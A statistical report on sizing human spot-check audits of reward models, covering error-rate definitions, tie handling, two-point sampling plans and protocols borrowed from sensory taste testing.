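# How many human comparisons are needed to audit a reward model

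## What a human spot-check of a reward model measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how much people would like the response. Developers of language models (the programs behind chatbots) use these scores when asking a person every time would cost too much. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a language model to write responses that score higher. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several responses and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Mistakes in the scores can therefore affect both what a language model learns and what its users see.

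A human spot-check, or audit, is one way to find out how common those mistakes are. In each blinded comparison, a person chooses between two responses without seeing their scores or which one scored higher. The auditor then counts how often these choices disagree with the scores. The number of comparisons needed depends on what counts as a mistake and what the auditor wants to conclude.

### From comparisons to scores

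Reward models learn from pairs. A pair is one prompt with two responses, and a human annotator (sometimes another AI system) marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), dominates current practice. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

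P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that the higher-scored response is preferred. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the training rule that goes with the formula. The penalty for each pair is log(1 + exp(rejected score − chosen score)), and training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty.

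The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the reward margin. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt therefore changes none of the predicted preferences. Because a score of 4.1 means nothing on its own, a person cannot audit it in isolation but can check how the model ranked two responses.

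In an invented example, a prompt asks how many days February will have in 2100. Response A correctly answers, "28, because a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it." Response B has a heading, bullet points and a confident explanation that 4 divides 2100, so the answer is 29. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 2.0, the formula gives a 69% chance that a person would choose B. If the pair had been in the training data with A marked as chosen, its penalty would have been 1.17, compared with 0.37 if the scores were swapped.

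RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for reward models, has many pairs of this kind. It crosses three styles of right answer with three styles of wrong answer, giving nine pairings. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the wrong answer has the fancier style in the hard pairings, and that a reward model whose scores depend on length or formatting does well on the easy pairings and poorly on the hard ones.

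The error rate, ε, is the share of pairs in a stated population on which the reward model contradicts the reference preference. The reference preference is the ranking that counts as correct, and the auditor has to define it before the audit. The February pair counts as one error whether B's score is higher by 0.8 or by 8.

A spot-check that counts wrong rankings ignores the margin, which is the gap between the two responses' scores. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model only has to order responses correctly, since any scoring that preserves the true order picks the same best response. That holds for best-of-N sampling, but less well where training averages scores over many responses, because an average depends on the size of the gaps. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) objects that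 a model can rank a pair correctly with dangerously low confidence, which counting errors will not reveal. The objection is fair, but a human choice between two responses carries no information about what the margin should be, so a spot-check made of such choices can measure little besides the ranking. How well the share of wrong rankings predicts the language model's behaviour after training is a separate empirical question.

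### Which pairs, whose preference, what about ties

A 5% error rate for a reward model has no meaning until the auditor specifies the population of pairs, whose preferences count and how to treat ties. Each of these choices can change the error rate by more than the difference between a good model and a bad one.

Malik and colleagues tested reward models by having them pick the one right response out of four. The top model in their results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, succeeded on 98.4% of the prompts about staying on topic and 66.3% of those with a precise instruction, such as answering without the letter u. Its overall failure rate therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Across the five domains other than the benchmark's special section on ties, the rate is 15.3% if the domains are weighted equally and 10.8% if they are weighted by number of prompts (both calculated from the published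 figures).

The score also depends on the format of the test. One AI judge in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) averages 90.28% on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs, and 75.80% on RewardBench 2, which mostly uses one right response among four. The change of format alone could produce a fall of that size. If a judge ranks 90.28% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it would rank the right response above all three wrong ones only 73.6% of the time (0.9028³). Errors on the same prompt are rarely independent, and the newer prompts are also harder, but a best-of-four failure rate still shouldn't be read as an error rate on pairs.

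Agreement with human votes also varies by language. On Spanish prompts in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Nemotron-4-340B-Reward matched human votes 62% of the time and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B 58%. On French prompts, Nemotron matched them 58% of the time and Skywork 66%. Some of that disagreement comes from label noise (wrong human labels) rather than reward model error. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports 191 label errors, confirmed by an AI arbiter, in the test portion of one widely used set of human preferences.

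For a reward model in use, the natural population is the set of prompts and responses it will score during training, in the proportions in which they occur there. The average error rate over this population can still hide a much higher rate in part of it. A model that errs on 2% of the pairs in nine-tenths of the population and 32% of those in the remaining tenth has an overall error rate of 5%. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) documents a related problem with bias scores. Leading reward models favoured the anti-stereotypical text for race and religion and the stereotypical text for gender and profession, and the two tendencies cancelled to give an overall score near zero. Errors cannot cancel in this way when they are counted, but a high error rate in a small group has little effect on the average. An auditor who cares about one group of prompts therefore has to sample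 it as a separate population.

The second choice, whose preference counts, can matter even more. In an extreme case from food research, *TasteBench* (2026) compared each of 627 untrained tasters with the average of the rest of the panel, and the median taster ranked 65% of pairs the same way. A reward model that copied one typical taster perfectly would therefore have an error rate of 35% against the panel. Five annotators of AI answers in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) agreed more, though only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47, compared with 0.077 among the tasters.

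A majority vote gives one ranking per pair, but that ranking depends on who votes. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) used three researchers in natural language processing. Their preference is a usable reference as long as it isn't taken for the view of the public. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently favour the opinions of some sociodemographic groups over those of others, so a panel drawn from a favoured group will find fewer errors. The statistician Ralph Bradley advised food companies in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (1953) that a consumer panel is useful only if it represents the market of interest.

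Ties are the most neglected of the three choices. Some pairs have no better response. For example, RewardBench 2 includes the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", to which "red" and "green" are equally good answers. A reward model gives each response a number, so it will almost always rank one above the other. People often call a tie instead. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the pairs on which two annotators disagreed had one annotator choosing a tie and the other choosing a response. When both chose a response, they agreed well.

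Suppose an auditor collects 200 human judgments, of which 20 are ties, and the reward model contradicts 12 of the other 180. The error rate depends on how the auditor counts the ties. A tie share of 10% is realistic. In a blinded comparison of two language models in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), one annotator judged 150 pairs, preferring one model in 77 and the other in 58, and called 15 ties.

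| Treatment of the 20 ties | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 12 / 200 | 6.0% |
| Leave them out | 12 / 180 | 6.7% |
| Count each as half an error | 22 / 200 | 11.0% |
| Count them as errors | 32 / 200 | 16.0% |

People who see no difference but are forced to choose will guess. A guess contradicts the reward model about half the time, so on average a forced choice has the same effect as counting each tie as half an error. Paired-comparison models can instead allow a "no preference" answer (Agresti, 1992). For an audit, it is probably cleanest to exclude pairs with no reference preference from the population and report their share. *Beyond Rubrics* excludes the ties section of RewardBench 2. Any of these rules is acceptable if the auditor writes it down before seeing the labels.

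### Detecting, certifying and estimating

An auditor may want to show that a reward model is bad, show that it is good, or estimate its error rate. People confuse these aims, but they need different samples. Bradley separated the first two in 1953, when he distinguished small tasting panels that look for a difference between products from quality-control panels that are interested in the lack of one. A panel that fails to find a difference has not shown that none exists, because it may have tasted too little or tasted badly.

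Suppose human labels are always right and an auditor checks 100 randomly drawn pairs. The figures below are calculated from the binomial distribution.

Suppose an auditor checks 100 comparisons and regards a 5% error rate as acceptable. Ten errors are enough to detect a problem, because a model with a true error rate of 5% would make ten or more only 2.8% of the time. Five errors are not quite enough to certify that the true rate is below 10% at the customary 5% significance level, because a model with a 10% rate would make five or fewer 5.8% of the time. Seven errors are inconclusive, since a 5% model would make seven or more 23% of the time and a 10% model would make seven or fewer 21% of the time.

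An auditor who only wants to estimate the error rate doesn't need a pass mark and can report a range. If 7 of 100 comparisons are errors, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% to 13.9%. That is narrow enough to distinguish a decent reward model from a very bad one, but too wide to choose between two decent ones.

Most audits end in a decision to use the reward model or send it back, and that decision can be wrong in two ways. The false-alarm risk, α, is the chance of failing a reward model whose error rate is acceptable. The miss risk, β, is the chance of passing one whose error rate is unacceptable. The running example in this report is an auditor who considers an error rate of 5% acceptable and 10% unacceptable, and who tolerates a false-alarm risk of 5% and a miss risk of 10%. These numbers are conventions, and someone who fears a bad reward model more than a delay might well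 accept a 10% false-alarm risk and a 5% miss risk instead.

One hundred pairs cannot meet that standard. If the auditor fails any model with eight or more errors, the false-alarm risk is 12.8% and the miss risk is 20.6%. Raising the cutoff to ten errors reduces the false-alarm risk to 2.8% but increases the miss risk to 45.1%. Changing the cutoff lowers one risk only by raising the other, so the auditor needs more pairs to lower both.

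Bradley's 1953 paper uses the same four numbers, two error rates and two risks, to test tasters. His example separates people who can pick the odd sample out of three 40% of the time from those who can do it 65% of the time, with both risks at 5%. Under a rule that allows early stopping, a taster at either level needs about 21 tests on average. So few tests are enough because 40% and 65% are far apart. An auditor of reward models who wants to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one has a much narrower gap to work with.

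### Why pairs, and what tasting has to do with it

The same statistics can be used for taste tests and reward models because in both cases people can say which of two things they like better but have no dependable scale for how much they like either. Two food researchers quoted in the 1953 paper called a numerical tasting scale a "rubber yardstick" because a wide gap between the scores of two samples shrank when a third, better sample was added. Different tasters also use different parts of the same scale. Comparing two samples avoids much of both problems and is easier on the taster's memory and palate, but it doesn't directly measure how large the difference is. Reward models are also suited to paired comparison because only the differences between their scores have meaning.

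The Bradley-Terry formula comes partly from taste testing. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, says that his interest in the subject came from sensory difference testing, and he reproduces a small example from his 1952 paper with Milton Terry in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets. Sun and colleagues write instead that the 1952 aim was to rank sports teams. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players, and describe the 1952 paper as an independent rediscovery.

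The pork data also show that pooling judges can hide their disagreement. Each diet came up in ten comparisons per judge. The first judge preferred the first diet in one of the ten, and the second judge preferred it in seven. The judges had strong and opposite tastes, but their combined results look like indifference, with the three diets winning 8, 12 and 10 comparisons out of 20.

Sensory scientists use several blinded tests, including the triangle test, in which a judge tries to pick the odd one out of three items, two of which are identical. No published study appears to have used these tests to audit a reward model. Researchers have tested the parts of such an audit only separately.

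*Reward Auditor* probably comes closest, since it treats the audit of a reward model as a formal hypothesis test. But it measures how far the model's confidence drops when prompts or responses are altered, for example by adding typos, and it collects no new human judgments. Two other studies borrow from psychology. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from educational testing to compare AI judges with human ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) studies choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice, in preference feedback.

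*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses a simulated stream of 10,000 items to test a method that combines AI labels with a limited number of human ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) simulates partial human checking on exam questions with known answers, so its "human" labels are never wrong. *EvoRS* (2026) uses the right kind of blinding with real annotators, who rank responses without seeing the reward scores. However, AI judges do most of the ranking, and people checked only 20 groups of four responses, or 120 pairs.

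## Sample sizes when human labels are correct

This section assumes that every human label matches the reference preference, because the required sample sizes are easiest to understand in that case. Real labels contain mistakes, which increase the number of comparisons needed.

An auditor draws n pairs at random from a population in which the reward model's error rate is ε. Each pair then has probability ε of being an error, and the number of errors, X, follows the binomial distribution:

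P(X = k) = C(n, k) × ε^k × (1 − ε)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs built from the same prompt are not independent, because whatever causes the model to make an error on one may cause errors on the others. Using one pair per prompt avoids most of this problem.

### When the sample contains no errors

If a reward model has error rate ε, the chance that it makes no errors on n random pairs is (1 − ε)^n. At a 10% error rate, the chance of no errors on 29 pairs is 0.9^29, or 4.7%. An auditor who sees 29 pairs without an error can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. In general, n pairs without an error put the rate below ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^n. For 95% confidence, n has to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε).

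| Error rate to rule out | Clean pairs needed (95% confidence) | Rule of three (3 / ε) | Chance that a model with half that error rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 23% |
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 22% |
| 2% | 149 | 150 | 22% |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 22% |

The third column is a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. The rule also gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n pairs with no errors, which is about 3/n. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, adds a "rule of five" for 99% confidence, rounding 4.6 up to five because it is easier to remember.

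Doctors use the rule for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. AI safety testers can make the same calculation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with no harmful outputs on 520 test prompts has a harm rate of at most 0.57%, with 95% confidence.

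If the true error rate were 10% or more, 29 random pairs would include at least one error at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model's error rate is below 10%. Suppose the auditor initially thinks the error rate is either 5% or 10%, with equal probability. Finding no errors in 29 pairs is 4.8 times as probable at 5% as at 10%, so that result raises the probability that the rate is 5% from 50% to 83%.

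A zero-error plan fails most good models. In the running example, the auditor accepts a 10% risk of passing a model with a 10% error rate, so 22 pairs without an error are enough. But a model with an acceptable 5% error rate would make at least one error in 22 pairs 68% of the time. Checking more pairs under the same rule would fail it even more often. To pass good models reliably, the auditor has to allow some errors, which requires a larger sample.

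### Telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one

A two-point plan starts from an acceptable error rate, ε₀, and an unacceptable one, ε₁. The auditor checks n pairs and passes the model if the number of errors is at or below a pass mark.

The share of errors in a sample varies around the true rate with a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)/n). For large n, the variation is close to a normal (bell-shaped) curve, on which 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average and 10% fall more than 1.282 below it. A cutoff that gives a 5% false-alarm risk and a 10% miss risk therefore has to satisfy two equations:

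cutoff = ε₀ + 1.645 × √(ε₀(1 − ε₀)/n)

cutoff = ε₁ − 1.282 × √(ε₁(1 − ε₁)/n)

Setting them equal and solving for n gives

n = ((1.645 × √(ε₀(1 − ε₀)) + 1.282 × √(ε₁(1 − ε₁))) / (ε₁ − ε₀))²

*Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (Christensen, 2023) gives the same formula for taste tests. With rates of 5% and 10%, the numerator is 0.3585 + 0.3845 = 0.743. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives 220.8, so the auditor needs 221 pairs. The cutoff is 7.4%, or 16.4 errors, so the auditor passes a model with 16 errors or fewer.

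The normal approximation slightly understates the risks here: the exact binomial risks of this plan are 5.3% and 10.1%, both just over their limits. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that finds an exact plan. For each pass mark, starting from zero, the search finds the smallest sample that keeps the miss risk within its limit and the largest that keeps the false-alarm risk within its limit. If the smallest is bigger than the largest, no sample size works, and the search moves to the next pass mark. A pass mark of 16 fails because the miss limit requires at least 222 pairs and the false-alarm limit allows at most 219, but a pass mark of 17 works.

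The exact plan for the running example is therefore to check 233 pairs and pass the model if it makes 17 errors or fewer. Its false-alarm risk is 4.6% and its miss risk is 9.9%. An auditor who swaps the limits, tolerating a 10% false-alarm risk and a 5% miss risk, needs about 239 pairs by the normal approximation, only 18 more than the 221 above.

The auditor should settle the sample size and the pass mark together. Increasing the sample to 250 pairs but keeping the pass mark at 17 would raise the false-alarm risk from 4.6% to about 8%. Recalculating the pass mark doesn't fully solve the problem, because the mark can only change by whole errors. Christensen describes a tasting experiment in which 297 tests give an 80.2% chance of detecting a difference and 300 tests give only 77.4%. The extra three tests raise the critical value by one, which lowers the false-alarm risk but makes a real difference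 harder to detect.

Models between the two rates can go either way. Under the 233-pair plan, a model with a 7% error rate passes about 63% of the time, and one with a 7.6% error rate passes about half the time. The plan makes no promise about such models. An auditor who would be unhappy to pass a model with an 8% error rate should set the unacceptable rate at 8%, and that is expensive:

| Acceptable rate | Unacceptable rate | Pairs needed | Expected errors at the acceptable rate | Expected errors at the unacceptable rate |
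|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 67 | 3 | 10 |
| 5% | 10% | 221 | 11 | 22 |
| 5% | 8% | 555 | 28 | 44 |
| 5% | 7% | 1,175 | 59 | 82 |
| 5% | 6% | 4,394 | 220 | 264 |

These figures come from the formula above, with the same two risks throughout. Because the gap between the rates is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the sample. For the same ratio between the rates, lower error rates also require more pairs to tell apart. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 1,180 pairs, over five times as many as distinguishing 5% from 10%.

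### Why finding no problem is not a pass

Suppose an auditor checks only 30 pairs to test whether a reward model's error rate exceeds 5%. At the 5% significance level, the auditor needs to find at least five errors to conclude that it does. A model with a 10% error rate makes four or fewer errors in 30 pairs 82% of the time, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the error rate is 5% or less.

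Researchers often treat a failure to find a difference as proof of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the claim rested on a test that failed to find a difference. Only 23% of the reports used a suitable test with a margin fixed in advance.

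To certify a reward model, the auditor has to reverse the test and start by assuming that the model's error rate is 10% or more. The auditor certifies the model only if a model with a 10% error rate would make as few errors as the auditor observed, or fewer, at most 5% of the time. Sensory scientists call this kind of test a similarity test. In Christensen's version, the tester assumes that two products differ by at least some limit, and rejects this assumption only if there are few enough correct answers.

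With 30 pairs, only a perfect score meets that standard. The same sample therefore has three possible outcomes:

- With no errors, the auditor can certify that the rate is below 10%.
- With one to four errors, the auditor can conclude neither thing.
- With five or more errors, the auditor has detected a rate above 5%.

Thirty pairs are nearly useless for this decision, because a model with a 5% error rate falls in the middle group 77% of the time and a model with a 10% error rate does so 78% of the time.

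Election auditors also start from the pessimistic assumption. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, try to refute the hypothesis that the reported winner did not win. Hand counts that match the electronic totals in every sampled precinct refute it. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, but it fails to refute the hypothesis and would normally lead to a wider investigation. The same burden of proof seems right for reward models, at least when a bad one would do more damage than a delay.

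Certifying one model takes fewer prompts than showing that one model is better than another. By Kaur's figures, if certification requires 299 prompts with no harmful responses, a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of being wrongly certified. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved that rate, an auditor needs about 3,679 prompts for each model.

An exact confidence interval shows both kinds of evidence at once. The usual version, the Clopper-Pearson interval, contains the error rates that the observed number of errors does not rule out as too low or too high. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the error rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many errors as were observed, and the upper limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. The auditor has detected a problem if the whole interval is above 5%,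 and has certified the model if the whole interval is below 10%.

A model with 17 errors only just passes the 233-pair plan, and its interval runs from 4.3% to 11.4%, which includes both rates. This doesn't contradict the pass. The interval allows a 2.5% risk on each side, whereas the plan allows a 10% risk of a miss, so ruling out a rate with the interval takes stronger evidence. Publishing the interval with the verdict would still be sensible, since it would show readers that the model passed narrowly.

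### Acceptance sampling

Factories have used two-point plans for decades under the name acceptance sampling. A buyer inspects a random sample from a delivery and accepts the whole delivery if the number of defective items in the sample is at or below a pass mark. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, part of the US standards agency's handbook, traces the standard tables to American military work during the Second World War. The international standard ISO 2859 descends from those tables.

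In commerce, the false-alarm risk is called the producer's risk, because a false alarm sends a good delivery back to the producer, and the miss risk is called the consumer's risk. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% and 10%, the values in the running example, as standard and attributes them to experience with sampling plans.

Klie and colleagues applied acceptance sampling to data annotation, where the "delivery" is a batch of labels and an expert inspects some of them. Their main analysis assumes a batch of 1,000 labels and compares acceptance sampling with estimating the error rate by an exact confidence interval. They used a strict standard (1% errors acceptable, 3% unacceptable) and a relaxed one (2% and 5%). Acceptance sampling required up to 50% fewer inspections, with what they describe as the same statistical guarantees.

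The largest reduction in sample size came from plans that can stop early, so an auditor who always checks a fixed number of pairs should expect a smaller one. An interval also gives an estimate of the rate, which a pass or fail result does not. In the running example, a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, half the gap between the two rates, would take about 292 pairs if the true rate were 5% and 554 if it were 10% (calculated from the normal approximation), compared with 233 for the fixed plan. Part of the difference comes from the interval's stricter limit on the risk of error, but an auditor who only needs a decision can reasonably use the smaller sample.

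Klie and colleagues also simulated the plans 1,000 times on two datasets with known label errors. In CoNLL-2003, which contains news sentences with labelled names, 6.42% of sentences contain an error, and the plans rejected almost every sample. They counted whole sentences because labels within a sentence depend on each other, much as pairs from one prompt do. In IMDB, which contains film reviews, the error rate is 2.01%. This rate falls between the acceptable and unacceptable rates under the strict standard, and the results were inconclusive. The relaxed standard usually led to acceptance.

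### When the size of the population matters

The calculations so far have ignored how many pairs the population contains, which is usually fine. Rivest compares the problem to finding a black grain in well-mixed sand that contains a few of them. A handful is enough, whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach.

Population size starts to matter when the sample is a large part of the population. An auditor who never checks the same item twice learns a little more from each check, because fewer unchecked items remain. Rivest uses the example of a county with 400 precincts and a winning margin of 1%. If a cheat dares to switch at most 20% of the votes in a precinct, stealing the election takes at least 10 corrupted precincts, or 2.5% of the total. The rule of three says to check 120 precincts. The exact chance of missing all 10 in a sample of u precincts is C(390, u) / C(400, u), which falls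 below 5% at 103. Aslam and colleagues give a formula that election officials can work out on a calculator:

u = (N − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/b)), rounded up

N is the number of precincts and b the number of bad ones to detect. For 400 and 10, it also gives 103.

For the two-point plan, the corrected sample size is approximately n / (1 + (n − 1)/N), where n is the uncorrected size and N is the number of pairs in the population. The running example's 221 pairs fall to 217 for a population of 10,000, 182 for 1,000 and 154 for 500. A common rule of thumb, which Klie and colleagues repeat, is to ignore the correction when the sample is less than a tenth of the population.

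The correction is valid only if the auditor draws conclusions about that population alone, as when checking a fixed file of 1,000 preference pairs for mistakes. An auditor who samples from a 1,000-pair test set to judge how the reward model will do in training needs the full 221 pairs, not 182, because the test set is itself a sample from a much larger population.

Auditing a fixed percentage therefore makes little sense. California required a 1% audit of election results, and Rivest points out that by the rule of three this is enough only if at least 300 objects are corrupt. A 1% check of reward model rankings would cover 20 pairs from a set of 2,000, far too few to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one. For a set of a million, it would cover 10,000 pairs, about 45 times as many as needed.

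## Test protocols borrowed from sensory science

The sample sizes above hold only if the judge always sees which response is better. Tasters often fail to notice a change of recipe and have to answer anyway, so food scientists have developed several ways of asking the question and the mathematics to calculate how much evidence each answer provides. With the same taster and the same two drinks, one protocol can take ten times as many trials as another.

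### What the judge sees and answers

Suppose a company wants to know whether people notice a little extra sugar in its lemonade. Recipe A is the old one, recipe B is the sweeter one, and each cup carries only a code. The company could run any of these tests:

- In a two-alternative forced choice (2-AFC), the judge gets one cup of each recipe, tastes both and says which is sweeter. The tester names the quality beforehand. Judges must be able to recognize and understand it, according to ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Directional Difference Test* (2025), one of a series of test methods from that standards body.
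- In a triangle test, the judge gets three cups, two of one recipe and one of the other, and picks the odd one out. Nobody tells the judge what sort of difference to look for.
- In a duo-trio test, the judge tastes a cup labelled as the reference and then two coded cups, one of each recipe, and says which of the two matches the reference.
- In a tetrad test, the judge gets two cups of each recipe and sorts the four into two groups of two by similarity.
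- In a same-different test, the judge gets two cups and says whether they are the same or different. Some pairs are matched (A with A, or B with B) and others are unmatched.

The exact wording of the instructions can change the task. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis—Tetrad Test* (2024) warns testers not to ask for the two most similar samples. Suppose the two cups of A score 1 and 2 for sweetness, and the two cups of B score 2.1 and 3. Sorting all four into two pairs by similarity groups them correctly, but the two most similar cups, at 2 and 2.1, come from different recipes.

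### Correcting for lucky guesses

A judge who notices no difference has a 1/2 chance of being right in a 2-AFC or duo-trio test, and a 1/3 chance in a triangle test or a tetrad test, where each sample has three possible partners. The same-different test has no fixed guessing probability, because such a judge can answer "same" every time.

A simple model removes the lucky guesses. The judge knows the answer with probability pd, and otherwise guesses with a probability pg of being right. The probability of a correct answer, pc, is then

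pc = pg + pd(1 − pg)

which rearranges to pd = (pc − pg) / (1 − pg). If 50 of 100 judges pass a triangle test, pd is 25%. On this account, 25 judges noticed the difference and a third of the other 75 guessed correctly.

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis—Duo-Trio Test* (2018) defines pd as the proportion of the population that can distinguish the products. This definition assumes that people are either "discriminators", who always notice the difference, or non-discriminators, who never do. Christensen considers this assumption almost always unreasonable, and ASTM acknowledges in a footnote that the formula for pd is a statistical "guessing model" and does not describe how people decide.

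The supposed share of discriminators also changes with the question. *Jan E.R. Frijters (1947–2022)* (Schifferstein, 2022) describes the psychologist's work on this puzzle. A judge gets two cups of drink A and one of a sweeter drink, B. The tester can ask for the odd one out, as in the triangle test, or for the sweetest, as in the three-alternative forced choice (3-AFC). A guess succeeds a third of the time either way, but judges do better when they know that the target is the sweetest. For one moderate difference in taste, the formula would give 13% discriminators in the triangle test and 45% in the 3-AFC (calculated from the model described next). The people and the drinks are the same in both tests, so pd cannot be a fixed trait of the people.

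### The Thurstonian model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the usual alternative in 1927. It assumes that the same drink produces a slightly different sensation each time. The sensations from recipe A follow a normal curve, and those from recipe B follow a curve of the same width centred further along. The distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations, is d′ (d-prime). At a d′ of 0, nobody can tell the drinks apart. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2025) describes a d′ between 0.5 and 1 as slight but perceptible, and one between 1 and 2 as moderate.

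In a 2-AFC, the judge has one sensation from each cup and picks the stronger. The gap between the two sensations averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, because both cups add noise. The judge is right whenever the gap is positive, so

pc = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. For a d′ of 1 this is 76%.

The duo-trio formula takes one more step. The judge picks the coded cup whose sensation is closer to that of the reference. Suppose the reference is recipe A. Two things would ideally happen: B tastes sweeter than the coded cup of A, which has probability a = Φ(d′/√2), and the reference falls on the less sweet side of the midpoint between the two coded cups, which has probability b = Φ(d′/√6). If both happen, the judge is right. If neither happens, the judge is also right, because the two mistakes cancel. The events are independent, so

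pc = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which is 58% for a d′ of 1. In a triangle test, the judge finds the two cups with the closest sensations and names the third. The answer is right if the odd cup's sensation is more than one and a half times as far from the average of the other two as those two are from each other. The probability of this, which Christensen writes as an integral, is equal to

pc = P(|V| > √3 × |U|)

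U is the gap between the two matching cups and V is the distance of the odd cup from their average, both rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. They are independent and normally distributed, with means of 0 for U and d′√(2/3) for V. For a d′ of 1, the probability is 42%, against 33% for guessing. For the 3-AFC, the formula is pc = ∫ φ(z − d′) Φ(z)² dz over all z, where φ is the height of the normal curve. This gives 63% for a d′ of 1.

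Describing a same-different judge also requires a threshold, the smallest gap in sensation that the judge will call a difference. Greengard, Hong and colleagues (2026) write this threshold as τ in *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models*. If two judges both have a d′ of 1, the one with a threshold of 1 has a calculated rate of calling pairs different of 58% for unmatched pairs and 48% for matched pairs. For the one with a threshold of 2, the rates are 26% for unmatched pairs and 16% for matched pairs. The judges are equally sensitive, but a tester who used only unmatched pairs would think the first was more than twice as sensitive as the second.

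In principle, d′ depends on the drinks and the judge but not on the protocol, so testers can compare results across methods. *The observed variance of dʹ estimates* (Hautus, van Hout and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which seven judges tasted water with orange essence under triangle, tetrad and "2-AFC with reminder" protocols (the last adds a reference sample to the 2-AFC). Average d′ did not differ significantly between the protocols, but with only seven judges, this is weak evidence that it is equal across them.

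### Why one protocol needs ten times the trials

The sample-size formula from the previous section also works here, with the guessing probability in place of the acceptable error rate and pc in place of the unacceptable one. The false-alarm risk is the chance of reporting a difference between identical drinks, and the miss risk is the chance of overlooking a real difference. The table uses a 5% false-alarm risk and a 10% miss risk (90% power). Its figures are calculated from the model and rounded.

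| Test | Correct by guessing | Correct at d′ = 1 | Apparent share of discriminators at d′ = 1 | Trials needed at d′ = 1 | Trials needed at d′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-AFC | 33% | 63% | 45% | 22 | 90 |
| 2-AFC | 50% | 76% | 52% | 28 | 108 |
| Tetrad | 33% | 49% | 24% | 78 | 990 |
| Triangle | 33% | 42% | 13% | 276 | 3,810 |
| Duo-trio | 50% | 58% | 16% | 311 | 4,280 |

The 3-AFC needs fewer trials than the 2-AFC but more cups (66 instead of 56), because each trial uses three cups rather than two. The triangle test needs 828 cups.

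Much of the gap comes from how the judge uses the sensations. Suppose the two cups of A produce sweetness sensations of 3.0 and 4.1, and the cup of B produces 4.4. A judge asked to name the sweetest cup correctly picks B, a strategy Christensen calls "skimming". A judge asked to name the odd one out compares distances, finds that 4.1 and 4.4 are closest, and wrongly picks the cup at 3.0. This triangle judge has the same sensations but does not know to look for sweetness, or that the target has more of it.

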